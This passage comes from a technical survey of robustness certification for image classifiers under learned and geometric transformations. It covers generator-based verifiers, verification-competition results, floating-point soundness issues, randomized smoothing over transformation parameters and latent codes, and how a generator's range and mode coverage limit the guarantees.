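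A deterministic certificate from ApproxLine requires the right label throughout every piece and every box. A probabilistic certificate gives lower and upper bounds on the share of codes along the segment that lead to the right label. A box counts toward the lower bound only if all of it has the right label, and toward the upper bound if any of it does. Both bounds hold with certainty because the program computes them without sampling; "probabilistic" refers to picking a code at random from the segment. Evenly spaced codes need not produce evenly spaced head angles, so a bound that covers 95% of the codes may not cover 95% of the angles.

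Mirman and colleagues tested a generator with 74,128 units joined to a classifier with 24,676 units that detects 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. Across 100 pairs of photographs, ApproxLine's two bounds were on average less than 0.002 apart, and it took under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of GPU memory, and a verifier that uses convex enclosures was faster but proved nothing. Random sampling, at 99.99% confidence, often reached the 60-second limit before it achieved the same precision as ApproxLine.

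In another test, the segment ran from the code of a face to the code of its mirror image, so the generated head turned. In the worst case, 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the whole path. When the path added a mustache instead, 30 provably stayed the same, including "bald" and "young". The attribute "no beard" kept its value on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path. A change in that attribute may not be an error, since a mustache is facial hair.

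These guarantees cover only the codes on the segment. The classifier may misclassify an image generated from a code just off it.

### Making each direction mean one thing

A path between two codes is useful only if the images along it change in the intended way. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, raise three objections to GenProve, the 2021 version of ApproxLine. GenProve needs an image for each end of the path, such as the same dog lying and standing. The path may change other properties too, so a face may appear to change gender as it turns. The path may also pass through a 90° rotation on the way to 30°.

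The GCERT framework slightly retrains an existing generator, then looks for directions in code space that each produce one kind of change. A certificate covers the segment from a code z to z + δ·v, where v is one of these directions and δ is the largest change allowed.

GCERT finds the directions with the matrix J, which describes how each number in the code affects each output near z. Suppose the generator sets brightness to 3(z₁ + z₂) and position to z₁ − z₂. Changing z₁ alone alters both. Here JᵀJ has rows (10, 8) and (8, 10), and its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Moving along (1, 1) changes only brightness, and along (1, −1) only position. For a real generator, GCERT first separates JᵀJ into a simpler matrix and noise, then takes the directions from the simpler matrix. The resulting changes in pixel space are roughly perpendicular near z, but they aren't guaranteed to match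 properties people would name, such as whether the eyes are open.

The retraining aims at a condition that Yuan and colleagues call continuity:

‖z − z′‖ / C ≤ d(g(z), g(z′)) ≤ C · ‖z − z′‖,

where C is a constant and d measures how much the meaning of the image changes. The upper limit prevents sudden jumps. The lower limit prevents two different codes from producing the same image, which also rules out the overshoot. If only the angle changes along a segment, a path from 0° to 90° and back to 30° would pass through 30° twice.

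But d has no formula, so nobody can compute C for a trained generator. A certificate still holds for the images on the segment, but whether those images include every rotation up to 30° depends on how well the retraining worked.

Restricting the codes to a line segment greatly reduces the computation needed for complete verification. For L layers of N units, the worst-case complexity is on the order of N²ᴸ, compared with 2ᴺᴸ for sets of higher dimension. With five layers of 100 units, that is about 10²⁰ compared with 10¹⁵⁰. Even 10²⁰ would be infeasible, but it is an upper bound, and real networks can produce far fewer linear pieces. Yuan and colleagues report sets around 60% tighter than the best earlier ones for geometric changes such as rotation. They also describe GCERT as the first method to allow complete certification for changes in weather, artistic style and facial expression. The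 exact results require a piecewise-linear generator.

### Sigmoid output layers

Most image generators end in a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), or a similar S-shaped function that squeezes any number v into a fixed range, so they are not piecewise linear. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) presents a verifier for such generators that certifies whole latent balls instead of segments. Its generators, trained with Wong and Kolter's method, use one sigmoid per pixel value, or 784 for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

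Verifiers usually enclose a sigmoid between two straight lines. For inputs from −2 to 2, a common choice of upper line allows an output of 0.67 at input 0, where the true output is 0.5. A solver may then report a counterexample that depends on a pixel value the generator can't produce at that input. A solver can treat a ReLU exactly by considering "on" and "off" separately, because the function is linear in each case, but a sigmoid has no linear pieces.

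Wu and colleagues use a technique called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which starts with a rough enclosure and tightens it only where a false counterexample appears:

1. Enclose each sigmoid between two lines and keep the rest of f∘g exact.
2. Ask Marabou, a solver for piecewise-linear networks, to prove that the label is constant. A proof for the enclosure also holds for the real network.
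3. If Marabou returns a counterexample instead, compare the output of every sigmoid in it with the true value. If all of them agree, the counterexample is real.
4. Otherwise, add tighter bounds to sigmoids that disagree and return to step 2.

Each new bound is a bent line through the true point. In the example, a line through (0, 0.5) with slope 0.19 on the left and 0.25 on the right stays above the sigmoid from −2 to 2 and excludes the output 0.67. Every bend adds a case for Marabou to check, so the program adds at most 30 bends in the first round and doubles the limit each round after that. Starting with fine-grained bounds on every sigmoid was much slower.

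Wu and colleagues first measured the largest latent radius they could certify for 100 correctly classified images, with a limit of 20 minutes per attempt. On MNIST digits with a learned shear, which slants the digit, linear bounds alone certified an average radius of 0.104. Solving the ReLUs exactly raised it to 0.139, and refining the sigmoids raised it to 0.157. The refinement increased the average time from 8 to 84 seconds. Across ten pairs of generators and classifiers, including some for fog on CIFAR-10, it increased the radius by 4.5% to 13% and took 2 to 18 times as long.

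These radii are small. The shear generator's code appears to have eight numbers, so a random code drawn from the prior network's Gaussian would typically lie at a radius of about 2.8.

The next table gives the number of images, out of 100 that an ordinary classifier labeled correctly, for which the method found a certificate.

| Learned change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
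| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

On MNIST, changes that move a digit's strokes are much harder to certify at radius 0.5 than changes to its brightness, contrast or sharpness. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall in the number of certified images to the classifiers, but an image may lack a certificate either because it has a real counterexample or because the verifier reached its 20-minute limit. Results for different types of change are also hard to compare, because each type has its own generator and therefore its own scale for the radius.

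Wu and colleagues then compared four ways to train an MNIST classifier. "Invariant" training is designed to find features that predict the label equally well under different conditions. "Generator-based" training, the method of Robey and colleagues, was the only one that used knowledge of the shear. The last two columns give the percentage certified among 500 images that each classifier labeled correctly.

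| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, generated shears | Certified, radius 0.05 | Certified, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Generator-based | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Generator-based training did best on every test with shears. The invariant and adversarial classifiers had almost the same accuracy on generated shears, but at radius 0.1 the verifier certified twice as many images for the adversarial one. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the perturbation set is a poor guide to robustness. Part of the difference in certified images could come from the solver, if the invariant classifier is harder to analyze.

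When verification fails with a real counterexample, the generator can display it as an image. A legible digit points to a fault in the classifier, while a garbled one suggests that the generator needs more training. The refinement also helps with ordinary norm balls. On one MNIST classifier with sigmoid units, it raised the number of certified images from 57 to 96.

### Generators in the verification competitions

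VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, runs every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked 13 tools on 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won in both years. It combines linear bound propagation with splitting the problem into smaller cases.

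Three benchmarks in the 2026 competition contain an image generator, and teams also entered tools for all three in 2025. The table lists the size of each and the best 2026 result. "Free inputs" are the numbers that may vary within one problem.

| Benchmark | Joined networks | Parameters | Free inputs | Problems | Solved by the best tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Shear generator and MNIST classifier | 342,000–855,000 | 8 | 72 | 72 |
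| cGAN | Generator of road scenes and distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |
| LinearizeNN | Generator of taxiway views and aircraft controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 60 |

The distribution-shift benchmark comes from the developers of Marabou and uses the approach of Wu and colleagues. In 2026, six tools each solved all 72 of its problems, proving 64 properties and finding counterexamples to the other eight. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries one attack and then bound propagation, solved 61. Problems of this size are now easy, at least at the radii the benchmark uses.

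The other two benchmarks verify a distance estimator and a controller instead of a classifier. In cGAN, the generator produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and the verifier checks that a second network's estimate stays close to that distance. Some of these networks are vision transformers. The two best tools proved eight properties and refuted 12, while several others proved none. In LinearizeNN, the generator turns an aircraft's position and heading into a camera view, and the verifier checks that the controller's response stays close to a simple linear rule.

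These problems are easier than their number of parameters suggests because they have few free inputs. A verifier can halve the range of each of five inputs to get 32 smaller problems, which it can bound much more tightly, whereas doing the same for 784 pixels would give 2⁷⁸⁴ problems. In a 2026 benchmark of deliberately difficult ℓ∞ problems on CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset, the best tool solved only 38 of 60. None of the three generator benchmarks contains a diffusion model.

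### Wrong answers and rounding errors

The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. Agate had the most of these failures, 955, and its developer traced the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck, which came second, and PyRAT, which came third, had none. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

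Some of these errors involve generators. On the distribution-shift benchmark, the tool ACT proved the same 64 properties as the leading tools but received seven penalties, so it either certified false properties or returned invalid counterexamples.

SobolBox illustrates a weakness in the scoring. It samples points and searches for the most extreme outputs, then reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound. On cGAN it received two penalties and credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool. The judges reject a claimed proof only if some tool produces a valid counterexample, and no tool did so for the ninth property.

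Another benchmark tests for such errors with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results on the benchmark's 60 problems, and α,β-CROWN gave one. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

A correct proof may not apply to the program that runs, because verifiers usually assume exact real-number arithmetic, while computers round the result of almost every operation. The 2026 rules now require a counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly. A counterexample that meets the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but cannot refute another tool's proof.

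In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether rounding can break the certificates of a formally verified program. The program, by Tobler and others, uses a Lipschitz bound and makes no rounding errors itself. Murray found pairs of inputs that refute its certificates on all three tested networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around ordinary test images found no errors at the radii people normally use.

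An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted its effect from the output scores. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in the usual 32-bit format, numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so smaller differences between the scores can disappear. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

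Murray's own certifier keeps the Lipschitz bound and adds a bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and still takes only milliseconds per image. The extra condition reduced certified accuracy only slightly on every tested network except the one for CIFAR-10. The theory covers only activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLUs but not sigmoids, so it does not yet apply to a generator with a sigmoid output layer.

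Rounding also occurs between the generator and the classifier. Ordinary image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, while a generator can output any number between 0 and 1. Rounding a generated image to the nearest storable values moves each pixel by up to 1/510, which usually takes the image outside S(x), so the certificate no longer covers it. A verifier could cover these rounded images by adding an interval of ±1/510 to every pixel before it reaches the classifier, but this would loosen the bounds.

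## Randomized smoothing over transformation parameters and latent codes

The verifiers described above must bound every layer of the generator and the classifier, which limits the size of network they can handle. Randomized smoothing avoids this limit because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Adding the noise to a brightness shift, a rotation angle or a latent code instead of the pixels can certify the smoothed classifier's prediction over a range of that parameter.

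Let g(z, x) be the image that a transformation with parameter z makes from x. Smoothing over z takes three steps:

1. Draw many values of z from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify each image g(z, x) with the base classifier and return the most common label.
3. Put bounds on the top two classes' probabilities into the formula of Cohen and colleagues, R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

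The radius R is measured in the units of the transformation parameter. For brightness shifts with σ = 0.2 and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.26. Adding 0.26 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image changes it by 14 in ℓ2 norm, far more than smoothing with pixel noise can certify. Levine and Feizi's flow noise uses the same method, with movements of brightness between pixels as the parameter.

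### The condition for a deployed classifier

The formula compares two votes on x, one with parameters centered on 0 and one with parameters centered on z₀. A deployed classifier cannot take the second vote, because it receives only the changed image g(z₀, x). It transforms that image again and votes on g(z, g(z₀, x)). The certificate therefore applies to its answer only if

g(z, g(z₀, x)) = g(z₀ + z, x).

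A transformation that satisfies this equation is additive. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) proved that the radius formula holds for every such transformation. *Position* likewise limits the standard smoothing guarantee to additive perturbations.

Adding z to every pixel satisfies the equation if pixel values have no maximum. In real images, pixel values are clipped at 1, so the equation does not always hold. For example, brightening the two-pixel image (0.7, 0.9) by 0.2 gives (0.9, 1), and darkening the result by 0.2 gives (0.7, 0.8) instead of the original.

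This loss can make a certificate false. Suppose a classifier reports an edge if the two pixels differ by at least 0.15. Because overexposure reduces contrast, it also reports an edge if the brighter pixel has reached 1 and the darker one has not. With σ = 0.1, it reports an edge in every noisy copy of the original with z below 0.3, which is 99.87% of the copies, so the formula gives a radius of 0.3.

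Now an adversary brightens the image by 0.2, and the classifier receives (0.9, 1). Every darker copy has a difference of only 0.1 and no overexposed pixel, so the classifier finds no edge. Copies brightened by another 0.1 or more are completely white and have no edge either. Together these are 66% of the copies, so the answer changes, even though 0.2 is well inside the radius.

Fischer and colleagues also consider how to certify an image that may already have been altered. In a test set, the original image is available and can be certified directly, but someone who receives a possibly altered image has to certify that image instead. This works for an additive transformation whose parameter can be positive or negative, because if the image was altered with parameter z₀, applying −z₀ restores the original. If the answer stays the same when the received image is transformed by any parameter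 smaller than R in magnitude, and z₀ is within that range, the original gets the same answer. If no transformation can undo the change exactly, a certificate for the received image does not guarantee anything about the original.

### Transformations with a simple formula

Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, call a transformation resolvable if applying it with one parameter and then another equals applying it once with a single parameter. That parameter need not be the sum of the two, since multiplying the pixels by 1.2 and then by 1.5 equals multiplying them by 1.8. The logarithms of the factors do add, so smoothing can add its noise to the logarithm.

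Gaussian blur is additive in the squared radius of the blur, so blurs of radius 3 and 4 combine into one of radius 5. Since blur cannot be negative, Li and colleagues use noise that is never negative, such as exponential noise. If this noise has mean m and the runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_A, the answer is safe for every squared radius α with

α < m · ln(1 / (2(1 − p_A))).

With m = 10 and p_A = 0.99, this allows α up to 39, which includes a blur of radius 6. The certificate covers only added blur, so for a received image it includes blurrier versions but not the sharper original.

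Li and colleagues treat shifts with reflection padding as resolvable and additive, but ordinary reflection loses information at the edge. Shifting the row 1, 2, 3 one place to the right gives 1, 1, 2, and shifting it back gives 1, 2, 2, so the 3 is lost. Wrapping the lost pixel around to the other side would make the shifts additive. They also treat brightness changes as resolvable, but they certify them without clipping, so their results do not cover overexposed images like the one in the example.

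### Rotation and scaling

Rotating an image on a pixel grid requires interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of up to four old ones. Two rotations by 15° average the pixels twice and give a slightly different image from one rotation by 30°, so rotation is not resolvable.

Fischer and colleagues keep the noise on the angle and bound the interpolation error. Let E be the largest ℓ2 distance between an image rotated twice and the same image rotated once by the total angle. If the base classifier predicts the same class everywhere within distance E, the error cannot affect the vote. They build such a base classifier with ordinary pixel smoothing, so each sampled angle requires a separate vote over pixel noise.

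The original image is unknown, so the program computes intervals that contain every image that could have produced the received one, then bounds the error over all of them. A version that needs less computation estimates this bound, E, from training images, and the estimate holds for a new image only with a stated probability. Fischer and colleagues report certificates for rotations of up to 30° on half of the inputs from Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet.

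Li and colleagues put no noise on the angle at all. They call rotation differentially resolvable, because a resolvable transformation (adding a pixel change) can turn any rotated version of an image into any other. Their method covers the curve of rotated images with ℓ2 balls:

1. Rotate x to N evenly spaced angles.
2. Use pixel noise to certify an ℓ2 ball around each rotated image, and let R be the smallest radius.
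3. Compute an upper bound M on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of the N images.
4. Certify the whole range if all N images have the same label and M < R.

The program finds M by measuring distances at finer steps between neighboring angles, then adding a margin to cover the angles between those steps. It computes the margin using a Lipschitz constant derived from the pixel values. This calculation doesn't run the classifier, and with 556 angles and 200 finer points in each gap, it took less than two seconds per CIFAR-10 image. A single grid of the same fineness would require votes at about 111,000 angles.

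The deployed classifier adds only pixel noise, so it never rotates an image a second time and does not need the additivity condition. The certificate requires the original image, so it is suited to measuring robustness on a test set. It also assumes the program blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image.

The amount of pixel noise strongly affects accuracy. For rotations of up to 30° on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 9.8% at σ = 0.25, 30.4% at σ = 0.5 and 20.0% at σ = 1. At the same noise levels, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 55.6% to 46.2% and then 32.2%.

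### Transformations learned by a surrogate network

Zoom blur and pixelation have no convenient formula from which to derive such bounds. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a network to imitate the transformation, with the structure

g(z, x) = H(F₁(z) + F₂(x)).

F₁ encodes the parameter, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns the sum of the two encodings into the changed image. If F₁ is linear and encoding a changed image with F₂ returns exactly the sum that produced it, then applying the transformation twice adds the two parameters, as additivity requires.

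Real networks do not return exactly that sum. Let J be the largest mismatch between how fast the encoding of the changed image varies with its parameter and how fast F₁ does. Hao and colleagues compensate by adding a second Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ₂, to the sum before it enters H. If σ₁ is the noise on the parameter, the radius becomes

R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2√(1/σ₁² + J²/σ₂²)).

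When J = 0, this is the ordinary formula. With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1 and J = 0.2, the radius is 29% smaller than the ordinary formula gives. A larger σ₂ lessens this reduction but damages the images more. A final correction shrinks the radius in proportion to the largest difference between the network's images and those produced by the real transformation. Both J and this difference are maxima over all allowed parameters, so a search that misses the worst case would make the radius too large.

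The table gives certified accuracy for single transformations. The limits in the last four rows are in the units of Hao and colleagues' parameters. Both groups also certify some combined transformations, which raise further problems.

| Transformation | CIFAR-10 limit | TSS | GSmooth | ImageNet limit | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | radius 4 | 63.6% | 67.4% | radius 6 | 51.6% |
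| Shift | 20 pixels | 80.8% | 82.2% | 100 pixels | 50.0% |
| Brightness | ±40% | 87.0% | – | ±40% | 70.0% |
| Rotation | ±10° | 70.6% | 65.6% | ±30° | 30.4% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 58.8% | 54.3% | ±30% | 26.4% |
| Rotational blur | 10 | – | 39.7% | – | – |
| Defocus blur | 5 | – | 25.0% | – | – |
| Zoom blur | 0.5 | – | 44.6% | – | – |
| Pixelation | 0.5 | – | 45.3% | – | – |

For rotation, the advantage of randomized smoothing over deterministic methods grows with the range of angles. DeepG, a 2019 verifier that uses linear bounds, certified 62.5% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10°, but only 10.6% for up to 30°. TSS certified 63.6% for rotations of up to 30°.

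### Noise on latent codes

Wong and Kolter applied smoothing to their learned set of CIFAR-10 corruptions. Their program draws a noisy latent code, decodes it together with the given image, and classifies the result. It uses 10,000 samples for each certificate, which has a 0.1% chance of error.

| σ | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, corrupted | Certified, radius 2.7 | Certified, radius 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
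| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 66.1% | 15.3% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% |

The certified accuracy of 86.7% at radius 2.7 is doubtful because it equals the accuracy on unaltered images. If it were correct, every correctly classified image would have a certificate at radius 2.7, but fewer than half would have one at 3.9.

No image had a certificate at radius 10.2, the radius that contains three quarters of the real corruptions' codes. Wong and Kolter suggest that the noise was too large, with a typical length of about 23 in a learned set of radius 28. The noise was probably even larger than that, because their codes have about 500 numbers, and noise added to that many numbers has a typical length of roughly 23 at σ = 1 but about 71 at σ = 3.19. Most of the votes would then come from codes far outside the learned set.

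A more basic problem is that these certificates do not cover the deployed classifier's predictions on changed images. The algorithm keeps the original image x fixed as the generator's second input, and the proof shows that the vote on g(z₀ + z, x) has the same winner for every z₀ within the radius. Taking that vote requires x, which could instead be classified directly.

A deployed classifier would receive g(z₀, x) and pass it to the generator as if it were an original image. If z₀ added fog, the generator would corrupt an image that is already foggy. Training does not ensure that applying two corruptions in sequence gives the same result as applying one whose code is the sum of their codes. The latent ball also depends on the input, so the same noise can have a different effect on the foggy image than on the original.

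The methods for rotation are hard to transfer to such a generator. Bounding the error as Fischer and colleagues do would require a base classifier robust to the whole difference between one corruption and two. Covering the set with ℓ2 balls, as Li and colleagues do, is practical only for very short codes, because 100 steps for each of eight numbers would require 10¹⁶ images. The GSmooth network is a generator with a certificate for changed images, but its structure makes it nearly additive, and its training uses known transformation parameters.

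### Noise on concepts and synthesized views

In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) certify concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts that people can understand and then use them to choose a label. Their generator turns a latent code into a list of concepts and then into an image. They add Gaussian noise to the code to certify an ℓ2 radius for it. They also flip each concept at random with probability ρ to certify a number of deliberate flips that cannot change the vote.

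With two classes and ρ = 0.1, suppose the winning class has 95% of the vote. If an adversary flips one concept, the share of copies with the new value rises from 10% to 90%. In the worst case, the winning class had all of the copies with the old value before the flip and half of those with the new one. After the flip it has 10% + 45% = 55% of the vote, so the prediction cannot change. If it had started with 94%, its worst-case share would be 46%, and there would be no certificate.

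The smoothed accuracies and certified radii use 1,000 samples at 95% confidence. On CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, ordinary classifiers generally had larger certified latent radii than concept bottleneck models. On RIVAL-10, which has ten easily separated classes, the radii were nearly identical for both types of model. Concept smoothing gave bottleneck models no consistent advantage either.

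The other results are empirical. Under direct attacks on generated bird images, bottleneck models were more robust to changes in the latent code but less robust to changes in the concepts. On RIVAL-10 with 36 concepts, random concept flips changed 3.11% of the bottleneck model's answers and 2.65% of the ordinary classifier's.

Both certificates assume that the smoothed classifier has access to the code or the concepts. If an encoder could recover z₀ exactly from g(z₀), a deployed classifier could add its noise to z₀ and the guarantee would apply. Zhang and colleagues test only generated images, whose codes they know. They also keep only images on which both classifiers agree and use the shared prediction as the correct label, so their accuracies are weak evidence of performance on real photographs.

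*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces noise with views from other angles. Given a radar image of a vehicle, a diffusion model generates up to ten new views, and the classifier's predictions on them are combined by vote. The results are all empirical. Under the strongest projected gradient attack, an undefended classifier's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 0.0%, while voting over ten views achieved 94.2%.

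The attacks targeted the classifier without the view generator, and Brignac and colleagues leave attacks on the complete defense to future work. Ten votes are too few for a useful certificate. Even ten unanimous votes establish with 99.9% confidence only that the winning class's probability is above 50.1%, which gives a radius of 0.003σ. This radius would cover changes in viewing angle, not the pixel changes used in the attacks.

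### Confidence and cost

As with pixel noise, the number of samples limits the radius. The table shows the limit for Gaussian noise at 99.9% confidence.

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

A certificate that combines several votes has to divide the permitted chance of error among them. To keep the total at 0.1% over 556 angles, each vote may have at most a 0.00018% chance of error. This lowers the limit for 10,000 copies only slightly, from 3.20σ to 3.01σ.

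Running the classifier takes up most of the computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that smoothing usually requires tens or hundreds of thousands of samples. TSS uses 100,000 for resolvable transformations and up to 10,000 at each angle for rotation, so 556 angles could require 5.6 million classifications. To reduce this number, the program stops sampling an angle as soon as its certified radius exceeds M, and it stops processing an image at the first angle that fails. Certification on one GPU then usually took under 200 seconds on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

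With a learned transformation, every sample also requires running the generator. If a diffusion model takes 50 steps to produce an image, 100,000 samples need 5 million steps, not counting classification. Each prediction at deployment also requires a vote over samples, though it needs fewer of them than a certificate does.

*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek et al., 2021) leaves the deployed classifier unsmoothed so that it runs no slower. It bounds the probability that a randomly drawn transformation changes the classifier's prediction. Each bound uses 30 batches of 200 transformed images and took 60 to 2,000 seconds to compute on CIFAR-10. The guarantee can still hold if a few rotation angles change the prediction, provided they are rare enough, but an adversary could choose those angles.

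The method's confidence also depends on an assumption about rare events. The method averages an exponential function of how much each transformation changes the class probabilities. The chance that all 30 batches underestimate this mean too far is negligible if the exponential's standard deviation equals its mean, but if the standard deviation is ten times the mean, the theorem guarantees only that the chance is at most 55%. A rare but very damaging transformation can produce such a spread.

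## How the generator's range and coverage limit the guarantee

A latent certificate covers only the generator's range, meaning the images it can make from the allowed codes. A real foggy photograph outside that range has no guarantee, even if the generator can make a very similar one. Yuan and colleagues describe their certification as sound and complete for changes such as weather, but both properties are defined over a segment of codes. Extending the result to real weather relies on the manifold hypothesis, the idea that meaningful images lie on a low-dimensional surface that a generator can approximate.

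In *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019) say a generator has representation error when its range contains neither a given image nor one close to it. They used generators trained on celebrity portraits to reconstruct faces from incomplete measurements. One generator removed a man's glasses and beard. Another failed on darker skin tones and accessories, which are uncommon in the training images. A certificate based on such a generator would give the least protection to people underrepresented in the training data.

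### Most pixel noise lies outside the range

Suppose a generator turns k numbers into m pixel values, with k smaller than m, and stretches distances by at most a factor L. Its range then has zero volume, for the following reason:

1. Cover the latent ball with small balls of radius r. This takes about C/rᵏ of them, for some constant C.
2. The generator maps each small ball into a ball of radius Lr in pixel space, whose volume is proportional to (Lr)ᵐ.
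3. The total volume is therefore at most a constant times rᵐ⁻ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as r does.

For a curve in the plane, halving r doubles the number of disks but quarters the area of each, so the total area halves every time.

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves the result for networks that alternate linear layers with ReLUs, sigmoids and similar functions. Continuity alone would not be enough, because some continuous curves fill a whole square.

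Random pixel noise added to a generated image therefore has zero probability of giving an image exactly on the range, and the result is usually off the range by most of the noise's length. If a generator turns k numbers into m pixel values and its range is nearly flat close to the image, on average a fraction k/m of the noise's squared length lies along the range. Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 generator turns 500 numbers into 3,072 pixel values, so the fraction is 16%. Noise of length 0.1 then leaves the image about 0.09 away from the nearby part of the range.

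A classifier can be stable on the generator's whole range and fail just outside it. For example, the generator g(z) = (z, 1 − z) produces only two-pixel images whose values sum to 1. A classifier that answers A when x₁ + x₂ is within 0.001 of 1, and B otherwise, answers A for every code, so the latent certificate is valid. Raising one pixel of a generated image by 0.002 changes the answer to B.

Arjovsky and Bottou also proved that a smooth classifier can perfectly separate real images from generated ones if both lie on low-dimensional surfaces that do not line up exactly. After 25 epochs of training, their GAN produced images that looked very good, but a new network still learned to tell them from real images with almost no errors. A classifier could therefore be right on generated images and wrong on real ones. Ordinary training gives little reason to expect this, but a latent certificate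 cannot rule it out.

### Joined and missing modes

Real images may form separate groups, called modes. Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, ask whether a picture of a bird can change continuously into a picture of a cat without showing something that is neither. If it cannot, a continuous generator cannot reproduce the two groups exactly. A latent ball contains the straight line between any two of its codes, and the generator maps that line to a continuous path of images. If the path starts at a bird and ends at a cat, it must pass through images that belong to neither group.

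*Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that a random code has a positive probability of producing an output in the gap between groups of data. The generator can avoid the gap only by leaving out one of the groups, which is called mode dropping.

Joining modes adds images to the perturbation set, so the certificate still covers the real changes but is harder to obtain. Dropping a mode removes real changes from the set, and their absence cannot be detected from the proof. Joining looks fairly harmless in Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 set, because the object usually stays the same as the generator blends fog into defocus blur and pixelation.

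A generator can make images in the gap rare by changing quickly there. Suppose the real data are the two numbers −2 and 2, the code is a single standard Gaussian number, and the generator stretches distances by a factor of at most L = 4. The codes that map into the gap then span an interval at least 1 long. An interval of that length centered on zero contains 38% of random codes. Moving it to one side lowers the percentage but makes one of the two numbers too common. With L = 40, the centered interval can be as short as 0.1 and contain only 4% of codes.

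Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove a general limit of this kind. For two equally common modes at distance d, the generated and real distributions must disagree by at least

Φ(d/2L) − 1/2

on the probability of some set of images. For d = 4 and L = 4, this is 19 percentage points. The limit does not depend on the number of pixels or the length of the code.

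If the modes are two equally common Gaussians of standard deviation σ, an exact match is possible, but it requires

L ≥ σ · exp(d²/8σ²).

When each mode has standard deviation σ = 1, the generator's Lipschitz constant L must be at least 7.4 for modes 4 apart and at least 90 for modes 6 apart. A large L tends to make training unstable, so many designs restrict it.

A steep generator produces few images in the gap between data modes, but this helps a certificate little, because the certificate must hold for every code, including the ones that produce these images. A Lipschitz certificate for the joined network also multiplies the generator's constant L by the classifier's, so raising L from 4 to 40 would divide the certified latent radius by ten.

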